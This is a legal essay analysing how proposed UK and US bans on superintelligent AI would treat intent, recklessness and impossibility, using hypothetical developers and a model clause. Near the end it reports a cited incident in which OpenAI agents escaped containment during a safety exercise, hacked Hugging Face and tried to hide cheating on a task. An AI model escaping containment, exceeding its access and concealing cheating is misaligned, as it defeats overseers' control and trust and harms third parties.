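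Legally, a person who believes a result is impossible does not seem to act with the purpose of causing it. According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, purpose requires a belief that the result is "at least possible". This requirement is well established, but the commission thought it had little practical significance because people who act on a desire nearly always think they might succeed. The commission left it out of its own definition of purpose because it complicated the definition and could cause confusion.

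Suppose a man has connected a switch to a bomb but is certain that the wire has since been cut. He flips the switch to show a friend that nothing will happen. He is not trying to set off the bomb, and if it explodes he is at most reckless or negligent. If he instead flips the switch because he wants an explosion and thinks the wire might just be intact, he is trying to set off the bomb. The case is harder if he wants an explosion but is completely certain that the switch is dead, and flips it anyway. Ludwig would allow that he may intend the explosion, but under the established rule he does not have that purpose. A jury might reasonably doubt that he was as certain as he claims.

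### Developer B's 5%

A 5% chance is well above "at least possible", so B's estimate does not rule out purpose, but it does not prove it either, because B's leaders might resemble either the sniper or the hunter.

Suppose developers approve a run that they think has a 5% chance of producing a superintelligence. If they want that result, have told their staff that it is the goal, and have designed the run to reach it, they have the purpose that an attempt requires, and their doubts are no defense. If they want a better coding assistant and regard the chance of superintelligence as an unwelcome side effect, they are reckless at most, and not guilty of an attempt.

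Duff's "test of failure", from his earlier work on intention, is one way to tell these apart. The test is whether the person would regard the action as having failed if the result did not occur. B's run produced an ordinary model. If the leaders were disappointed, that suggests they had wanted more. The test is less clear when a company has two goals, because the run can fail at one and succeed at the other. But a superintelligence only has to be one of B's goals, just as a sniper who also wants to test a new rifle is still trying to kill.

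The budget can help to show what the leaders wanted. Suppose the run cost $10 billion and B expected an ordinary model to earn $4 billion. The leaders were then paying $6 billion for something else. If that was the 5% chance of a superintelligence, they must have valued a superintelligence at $120 billion or more, since 5% of $120 billion is $6 billion. This would be strong evidence of purpose. If B had expected an ordinary model to earn $12 billion, the run would have been worthwhile without any chance of a superintelligence, and the budget would show very little. (B might also have overspent to impress customers or to keep its engineers from leaving.)

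B's lawyers might propose a rule that nobody intends a result they consider less than, say, 10% likely. That rule would work badly for research. A company that wants a superintelligence might fund 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Under the rule, the company would not be attempting to build a superintelligence in any of its projects, even though it would probably end up with one.

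B's leaders might also have approved only the first stage of the run, planning to continue if the early results were good. Conditional plans like this have caused difficulty in English law. In *R v Husseyn* (1977), a man tampered with the door of a parked van containing a hold-all. The Court of Appeal held that someone who means to steal only if he finds something worth stealing does not yet intend to steal. The Law Commission disliked this and recommended that a conditional intent should count as intent, relying on a later conspiracy case in which Lord Nicholls said that an agreement to rob a bank if the coast is clear is still an agreement to rob it. B's plan is much more like waiting for the coast to clear than like looking for something worth stealing, because B already knows what it wants.

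### Mission statements and internal forecasts

The most obvious evidence of purpose is what companies say they are trying to build. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, announced in June 2024 that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, says the company "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote on Meta's website that the company's vision was to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone".

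All three companies published these statements when building a superintelligence was legal, so they are not evidence of a crime. But if one of the companies continued the same project after a ban, prosecutors would use its statement to show what the project was for.

Safe Superintelligence's statement would be the most useful to prosecutors because the company named a single product and could not easily claim that a large run was for something else. OpenAI and Meta could make that claim more easily because they sell other products. OpenAI's Charter also defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The model offense sets a higher bar, nearly all domains, so a company could pursue the Charter's goal without intending the crime. Meta's "personal superintelligence" might mean little more than a very good assistant. Prosecutors must prove that a company's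 leaders intended to build the kind of system the statute describes, whatever they called it.

Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose counts unless the condition removes "the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law. A plan to build a superintelligence only if the ban is repealed is therefore not a criminal purpose. A company might argue that a plan to build one only if it is safe isn't criminal either, since the legislature was worried about danger. A prosecutor would answer that the model offense bans every superintelligence, including any that its developer considers safe. The prosecutor has the better argument, because the ban would achieve little if developers could decide when it applied.

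B's leaders could truthfully have written both the mission statement and an internal forecast of failure, since they could want to build a superintelligence without expecting to succeed. The forecast may even help the prosecution, because it shows that the leaders considered the possibility of a superintelligence and went ahead.

Forecasts written after a ban would also be suspect, because a company could ask its researchers for low estimates to keep on file in case of prosecution. A court should give more weight to forecasts that affected decisions, such as the revenue projections used to set the budget. The best evidence for the defense might be a rule, adopted before training began, to stop if the model came close to superhuman ability in too many domains. A company that planned to stop short of a superintelligence, and had the tests and staff to do so, was probably not trying to build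 one.

### An engineer who works only for pay

An engineer at A replaces broken chips in the data center. She earns the same salary whether the run succeeds or fails and doesn't care which. Producing a superintelligence is not her purpose, even though it is her employer's.

Motive alone does not protect her. A contract killer may also work only for money, but his client pays him to kill, so the death is his means of getting paid. If the engineer's contract promised her a large bonus for reaching superintelligence and she worked toward it, success would likewise be her means of getting paid. Even without a bonus, she could have the necessary intent if, like the airliner bomber, she was virtually certain of the result but did not want it.

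Prosecutors might instead charge her with helping her employer's attempt. The charge would depend on what she knew about the leaders' aims and on what local law requires of an accomplice. An engineer who knew only that she was repairing a large computer would have a good defense.

### An executive who says it was only marketing

Suppose an executive is convinced that current methods cannot produce a superintelligence at any scale, but promises investors one because that is the easiest way to raise $2 billion. If a jury believes that he thought the result was impossible, he is not guilty of an attempt. His scientists may still be guilty if they believed the project could succeed and directed the training run toward a superintelligence.

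The executive would have difficulty persuading the jury. Oviedo, who sold fake heroin, also said he was only cheating his customer, and his jury did not believe him. The executive would be more convincing if he had privately mocked the goal or spent most of the money on something else. If he put the whole $2 billion into the run, he would appear to have believed it could work.

The defense could also amount to a confession of fraud. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying it would expand the business when they really wanted it to pay off debts. They argued that they had misstated only their intentions. Lord Justice Bowen replied that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, that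 a stated opinion can be a false statement if the speaker does not sincerely hold it. If an executive told investors that he believed superintelligence was within reach, and then swore in court that he had always thought it impossible, he would give the investors' lawyers most of the evidence they needed to prove fraud.

He could have avoided the fraud by telling investors that success was very unlikely. But if he had also said he was trying anyway, he would be in the same position as B's leaders, with a stated goal he was very unlikely to reach.

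The penalties might affect which defense he chose. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum the US bill proposes for attempting to violate the ban, so admitting to fraud might gain him little. In England, the maximum for fraud is ten years, while the draft UK bill allows a life sentence, so an executive there might prefer to admit to fraud.

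## How the wording of a ban decides whether impossibility matters

An impossibility argument that fails against one offense may succeed against another, depending on how each is worded. The model offense bans a finished superintelligence and any attempt to produce one, so the developers' guilt has depended mostly on the law of attempts. Of the two bills introduced in September 2026, the UK bill would make working toward a superintelligence a crime in itself, whether or not the work produces one. The US bill would also ban AI systems that show certain warning signs.

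### The UK bill's definition

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the UK bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published the draft on September 7, 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Alex Sobel introduced the bill the next day. The definition that Pinsent Masons quoted after the introduction matches clause 3 of the draft, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". Other clauses may also have changed, and at least one needed to. Clause 20 of the draft sets the penalty for an offense under clause 13(7), but the offense is in clause 13(9), and clause 13(7) only requires a minister to review an assessment.

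Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention human cognitive performance, so a system that could disable the country's police and military computers might qualify even if it did ordinary office work badly.

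Much of the expert evidence that Developer A, the large laboratory, would use under the model offense is therefore irrelevant here, because doubts about whether machines can match people at everything do not show that machines could never defeat the authorities. The word "circumvent" is also easy to satisfy, since human criminals circumvent the police every day. The requirement of serious damage to national security narrows the definition more.

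A's leaders might answer that they expected their superintelligence to be obedient and harmless, but that would not help them much, because clause 3 is about what a system *can* do. They would have a better argument if they had sincerely believed that the system could not overcome the authorities, but this is hard to believe of people who expected it to outperform every hacker and every general.

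### Activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence

Under clause 7(1)(a), a person commits an offense by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligence. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the activities succeeded or could have succeeded. Developer A therefore commits the completed offense no later than the first day of its training run, even though the run later fails.

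Under clause 7(3), it is no defense that the defendant intended to produce benefits, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was an adjunct to other research. The clause does not mention impossibility, so A's lawyers might argue that Parliament deliberately left that defense available. This argument is weak because impossibility would not disprove any element of clause 7(1)(a).

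"Designed" could cause more trouble, because it might refer only to what the developer was trying to do. People would ordinarily say that a perpetual motion machine is designed to run forever, although none ever will. On this reading, Developer C, who typed a prompt into a laptop chatbot, has committed an offense with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. If a place like Minnesota, which protects people who use absurd means, copied the clause, C would lose that protection too, because it applies only to attempts and C would be charged with the completed offense.

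A court that wanted to spare C could hold that activities are "designed to develop" something only if they are at least roughly suited to producing it. But if current methods can't produce a superintelligence at any scale, A could then argue that its run wasn't suited to producing one either. I think courts are more likely to apply the ordinary meaning, and prosecutors to leave people like C alone.

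Facilitation makes the offense much broader. Under clause 7(2), it includes activities designed to produce a material improvement in any "precursor skill". There are four of these to begin with:

- gaining unauthorized access to computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

The skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. But a security company could still be guilty of the main offense if it trains an AI agent to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix the weaknesses, even if the company never thought about superintelligence.

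For such a company, impossibility is doubly irrelevant. Clause 7(2) treats an effort to improve the skill as facilitation, so the company could not defend itself by proving that no method can produce a superintelligence. Without that clause, the defense might have worked, because normally nobody can facilitate something that cannot happen. Developer B could be convicted in the same way if its leaders wanted the run to produce a better autonomous hacker, even though they put the chance of a superintelligence at only 5%.

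The clause may also apply to the engineer who replaces broken chips at A and does not care whether the run succeeds, because she intentionally takes part in activities that someone else designed. Clause 22 offers individuals a defense, but she would have to show that she did not intend to participate in such activities, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. She would probably fail the second requirement if she had read her employer's mission statement.

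### Recklessness and a substantial risk

Clause 7(1)(b) covers people who act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing a superintelligence or facilitating its development. Clause 8(1) requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could have that effect. It also requires that the person failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

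Impossibility matters again here, although not as a defense in the usual sense. The prosecution has to prove that there was a substantial risk, and a developer can answer that there was none. B is the most natural defendant, because its leaders knew they might get a superintelligence, even if they did not want one.

The draft does not define "substantial". Whether a 5% chance is substantial depends on the harm, so a 5% chance that an airliner will crash is a substantial risk, while a 5% chance of rain usually is not. If a superintelligence would be as dangerous as the bill's supporters think, a court would probably treat 5% as substantial. Some of the best evidence against B would then be its own internal forecast.

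B's lawyers could reply that the forecast was wrong and the real chance was zero. That argument works only if the court judges the risk with hindsight. A court would more likely ask what informed people could have known when the run began. Judged with hindsight, the clause would punish almost nobody except developers who succeeded, and Parliament probably didn't write an offense of *risking* a superintelligence for that purpose.

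The three claims about why a project "could not succeed" have different effects under this clause. If B's run was too small, it might still have taught B or its competitors how to build a bigger one, which could count as facilitating the development of a superintelligence. If current methods fail at any scale, the run might still have produced a model that helped researchers find a better method. B could rule out these risks by showing that no method works, but of the three claims, that one is the least likely to convince a court. Otherwise, B would have to show that its results were of little use to anyone.

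Clause 8(2) makes B's position harder by presuming a substantial risk if the developer's activities led to, or were materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. B's run produced a capable model that is probably better at hacking than B's previous one, so a prosecutor could begin with a test of the model's hacking ability and leave B to explain why the improvement did not bring superintelligence any closer.

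It is unclear whether B would be allowed to explain. Clause 8(3), which lets prosecutors use a failure to take required precautions as proof of recklessness, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". Clause 8(2) does not include those words, so a prosecutor might argue that its presumption is conclusive.

An English court would probably resist that reading. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords considered a drugs law that appeared to make defendants prove that they had not known what they were carrying. Most of the judges interpreted it as requiring defendants only to produce some evidence, after which the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. If courts treated clause 8(2) similarly, B could call skeptical researchers, and prosecutors would then have to prove a substantial risk to that standard. They might still succeed, because experts can agree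 that a method might work even if they disagree about whether it will.

The presumption would not apply to C's prompt or to the medical scan reader that Developer D built believing it was illegal, because neither improved any of the four skills. Neither created a substantial risk, so both developers would be safe from this charge.

### Automated research and the penalties

Clause 14 makes it an offense to intentionally engage in activities that fall within the description of a "precursor accelerant". An accelerant is a scientific or technological objective that would, if achieved, make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft names one accelerant, automated AI research and development.

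More precisely, the objective is to enable AI systems to carry out much of this research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having a scientist approve them before each stage, although the approvals would slow the work and might become a formality.

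A laboratory that builds such a system cannot defend itself by saying that automated research will never lead to a superintelligence. It might argue from the words "reasonably be expected" in the definition of an accelerant, which are close to the draft's wording, that nobody could reasonably expect automated research to have that effect. But Parliament would already have told ministers to list automated research as an accelerant, and a court would be reluctant to decide that Parliament's only named example did not fit its own definition.

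A laboratory that tries to automate research and fails is in a less certain position. The accelerant is an objective, so pursuing it is probably enough to commit the offense. But "activities falling within the description" could also mean research that AI systems actually carry out, and then a failed project would be only an attempt.

The maximum sentence for individuals is life imprisonment under both clause 7 and clause 14. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the offense continues. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could owe up to £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the offense continues.

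Impossibility could still affect the sentence. Clause 17 requires judges to consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation, but it doesn't list whether the method could have worked. General English sentencing rules also require a judge to consider the harm that an offense caused, was meant to cause or might foreseeably have caused. A could argue that its run caused no harm and that it intended none, but the judge would still have to consider any harm that was foreseeable.

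Clause 17 also requires the court to confiscate and normally destroy any model, data, software or equipment used in or produced by "the development, training, testing, deployment or operation" of a superintelligence. A's lawyers might object that A never developed a superintelligence, so its ordinary model did not come from developing one. A court would probably reply that development is a process that can produce things before it is finished or even if it fails. Under the lawyers' reading, A could be convicted and still keep everything it needed to try again.

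### An attempt to commit the UK offense

The general law of attempts would apply to clause 7 automatically, but clause 7(1)(a) already covers most of what an attempt charge would cover under the model offense. Charging someone with attempt as well would in effect mean charging them with trying to engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence.

An attempt charge could catch people slightly earlier. Suppose A's engineers have rented a data center and are typing the command to start the run when the police arrive. If a court thought the forbidden activities began only with training, the engineers could still be guilty of an attempt. But renting the data center for this purpose would probably already count as a forbidden activity.

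The law of attempt would matter more if courts decided that "designed" activities must be suited to their purpose. C would then be innocent of the completed offense but could still be guilty of attempting it, because English law has no exception for absurd means. The same would be true of an investor who sends money to a superintelligence laboratory that is really an undercover police operation, because the money cannot facilitate anything but the investor believes it will.

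An attempt charge would add almost nothing to the reckless offense, because an attempt requires intent, and a prosecutor can already charge a developer who intends to produce a superintelligence under clause 7(1)(a).

### The US bill and its warning signs

The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) defines superintelligence more broadly. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the definition includes any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

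The first part of this definition sets a much lower bar than the model offense does. A system that equals a competent professional in law, programming, medicine and translation might qualify even if it cannot do many other jobs. The words about modification lower the bar further, because a developer who argued impossibility would have to show that neither the finished model nor anything someone could easily turn it into would meet the definition.

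The bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quoted its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Using the system only inside a company would count as deploying it.

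The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also mentioned the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

If the bill treats every listed trait as a precursor, prosecutors would only need to prove that a system displayed one. They would not have to show that the trait could lead to a superintelligence, because Congress would have already decided that it could. A's run failed to produce a superintelligence, but the resulting model might well be able to hack into a computer. A would then be guilty of a completed offense, and expert testimony on the limits of scaling would be irrelevant.

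C could be breaking the law before typing the prompt. Even a small chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a broad reading of the capacity to deceive humans might make possessing one illegal. A court would surely look for a narrower reading, perhaps one that required the system to deceive people in pursuit of its own goals.

Impossibility matters more if prosecutors must prove that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, as they might for an unlisted trait. A could argue that if no method can produce a superintelligence, no trait could lead to one. But "could" is an easy standard to meet. In the Georgia HIV case, the appeals court treated even a theoretical possibility as a possibility, and a prosecutor would argue the same about AI.

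For an unlisted trait, A might do better to argue that the law is too vague. Under *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), a US criminal statute must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits. Almost any useful ability, such as reading quickly or remembering instructions, could in some way lead to a superintelligence. The six listed traits are easier to defend against a vagueness challenge, although "greatly accelerate" would still cause disputes.

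### Violations and attempts to violate

According to the sponsors' summary, anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's bans and pauses would face penalties. These include the 20-year maximum prison term for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolution. Schlangen's account of the bill itself describes criminal penalties for both reckless and intentional violations.

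A court would apply the words of the statute, not the summary. If the penalty provision mentioned only violations, a developer who tried to build a forbidden system and failed would not be guilty of an attempt, because there is no general federal attempt statute.

Whether the law punishes attempts or only violations might not matter for A, since its ordinary model could violate the ban on precursor traits. It would matter more to a small company that tried to build an automated AI researcher but produced a program that could only correct spelling. The program has no forbidden trait, so the company is innocent if the law punishes only violations. If the law also punishes attempts, the company is probably guilty.

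A recklessness standard would make B's position worse. B's leaders could be guilty without wanting a superintelligence, or even a precursor trait, if they consciously ignored a serious risk that their model would display such a trait. Their 5% estimate was for superintelligence, and they may have thought it far more likely, perhaps almost certain, that the model would be good at hacking.

### Sponsors, critics and prospects

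*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, presented the US bill as a way to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers to a task and tried to hide their cheating. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, Sanders told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies build more advanced AI if their leaders admitted they were losing control.

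This is a reasonable case for acting before anyone builds a superintelligence, and it explains why the sponsors included precursor traits. But an incident involving existing agents is better evidence that those agents need tighter controls than it is evidence that the next generation will be superintelligent.

Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. He notes that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both traits the bill lists. He also points out that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly designing better AI) only once and never defines it.

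He is probably right about hacking. His argument about automated research is weaker, because a press release does not determine what a statute means, and automating parts of the research is different from automating all of it. The sponsors may also accept some of the breadth he objects to. According to their summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, so they evidently expect some systems to have them. Companies would still not know whether possessing such a system is a crime while they wait for the agency to act.

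Other critics share the sponsors' worry but want a different law. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

Republicans control the current Congress, and Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to advance because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican votes. Impossibility would matter little under such a bill if it banned specific ways of using AI in research, not just research that could lead to a superintelligence.

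Sobel told the British Parliament that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He wrote in PoliticsHome that he had earlier proposed giving ministers a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, but he considers shutdown powers too limited for systems smarter than the people trying to control them. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on September 11 asking him to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

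The government declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate, for November 13. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, so this one had little chance of going much further.

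### Four ways to write a ban

The offenses in the two bills and the model offense illustrate four ways to write a ban. A legislature can ban the result and attempts to reach it. It can ban activity whose purpose is to reach the result, as clause 7(1)(a) does, or conduct that creates a substantial risk of it, as clause 7(1)(b) does. It can also ban something measurable, such as using more than a certain amount of computing power or building a system that passes a particular test.

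The table gives the likely verdict on each developer in a place that has abolished the impossibility defense. It leaves out the UK draft's rules on precursor skills, which would make more developers guilty.

| What the law bans | A: expected success | B: put success at 5% | C: typed a prompt | D: built a scan reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result, plus attempts | Guilty of an attempt | Guilty of an attempt if its leaders wanted a superintelligence | Guilty of an attempt, unless the law excuses absurd means | Not guilty |
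| Purposeful activity | Guilty | Guilty if its leaders wanted a superintelligence | Guilty, unless the activity must suit its purpose | Not guilty |
| Conduct that creates risk | Guilty if the risk was substantial and unreasonable | Same as A | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A measurable input or capability | Guilty if over the limit | Same as A | Not guilty, unless the chatbot is over the limit | Not guilty, unless the reader is over the limit |

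A ban on purposeful activity leads to nearly the same verdicts as a ban on the result and on attempts to achieve it, but prosecutors do not have to show that A took a substantial step or went beyond preparation. It would also be attractive in Austria or Japan, where an attempt may go unpunished if the method could never have worked, because A would have committed the completed offense rather than an attempt.

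The disadvantage is that guilt depends entirely on the developer's purpose, so B's leaders may go free after a run exactly as dangerous as A's.

A ban on risky conduct treats A and B alike and does not cover C. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but it brings back the scientific dispute that modern attempt law avoids. A presumption like the one in clause 8(2) makes prosecution easier, but it also means convicting some developers whose improvements were harmless.

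A ban with a measurable limit leaves little dispute about impossibility. A court can look at which chips a company used and how long it ran them, and estimate whether the run reached the US bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. If A exceeded the limit, it could not avoid liability by proving that its run could never have produced superintelligence, just as a driver who speeds on an empty road cannot avoid a fine by proving that a crash was impossible. If A tried to exceed the limit but fell short because half its chips were broken, the case would be an ordinary failed attempt, and the court would not need to decide what intelligence is.

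Limits on inputs can be much too broad. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reported that in March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects" until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. A rule like that would block a data center for medical research as well as one that A plans to use for a superintelligence.

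Limits on computing power can also become too narrow. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could stay just below a limit of 10^25 operations and train a model that would have needed about 2.7 × 10^26 at the start. A regulator could lower the limit, but only if it noticed the improvement in time, and each reduction would affect a larger number of ordinary companies.

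Limits on capabilities do not have this problem, because they apply to what a system can do regardless of how much computing power it took. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it. A fair law would need to let developers report an unexpected ability without confessing to a crime. Clause 23 of the UK draft would require the government to set up a self-reporting scheme for roughly this purpose.

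A ban would probably work best if it combined a measurable limit with an offense of purposeful activity. The limit could cover large laboratories such as A and B without any inquiry into what they hope to build, and the offense could cover people who deliberately try to build a superintelligence below the limit. Impossibility would then matter in only a few cases, most of them involving small developers with strange methods.

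### A clause that excludes the defense

A legislature that prefers to ban the result, or purposeful activity, could deal with impossibility directly. A suitable clause might read:

> (1) A person may be guilty of an offense under this Act, or of attempting to commit one, even if the person's methods, or any other methods, could not have produced a superintelligence.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) applies only if the person's purpose was to develop a superintelligence as this Act defines it, and the person believed that success was possible.
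>
> (3) When deciding what the person intended or believed, and when passing sentence, a court may consider whether the methods could have worked.
>
> (4) Subsection (1) does not apply if no one with relevant expertise would have given the methods a realistic chance of success.

English law would hardly need subsection (1), because the Criminal Attempts Act already has a similar rule. The subsection would be more useful in a US federal ban, because defendants there can still base an argument on a few old decisions. The words "or any other methods" also prevent a defendant from arguing that nobody can attempt to build something that cannot exist.

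Subsection (2) protects D, who was mistaken about the law, and anyone who wanted only an ordinary product. Subsection (4) protects C and the engineer who trains a tiny network on ten old computers. A could not use subsection (4) as long as informed researchers disagreed about scaling.

The clause still covers people who endanger nobody. Three founders might rent a few hundred chips for a month to test a theory that a handful of specialists find interesting. If they hope to produce a superintelligence, they are guilty even if they produce only a mediocre chatbot. Under the UK draft's penalties they could face life imprisonment, although a judge who considered subsection (3) would presumably be far more lenient.

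A ban that requires belief in the method also treats sincere people more harshly than cynics. The founders are guilty of this offense because they believed in their theory, but an executive who raised $2 billion for a project he thought was impossible is not. A legislature could remove that requirement, but the law would then punish people for pretending to attempt a crime.

A clause making impossibility irrelevant should not apply to an offense based on risk. If the prosecution must prove a substantial risk, the clause would contradict that requirement or effectively remove it. Under a better rule, the court would judge the risk from the information reasonably available when the developer acted. Developers could then rely on what was known at the time, but not on a failure that nobody had foreseen.

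Safety researchers might have the most difficulty with the clause. Suppose a government institute hears of a new training method and runs a small version to find out whether it could produce a superintelligence. The researchers are worried because they believe it could. They can say that their purpose was to learn about the method, but a prosecutor might answer that the experiment was meant to see whether it would work. They would be legally safer if they had planned to stop well before producing a superintelligence, and safer still if the legislature had written an exception for authorized research.
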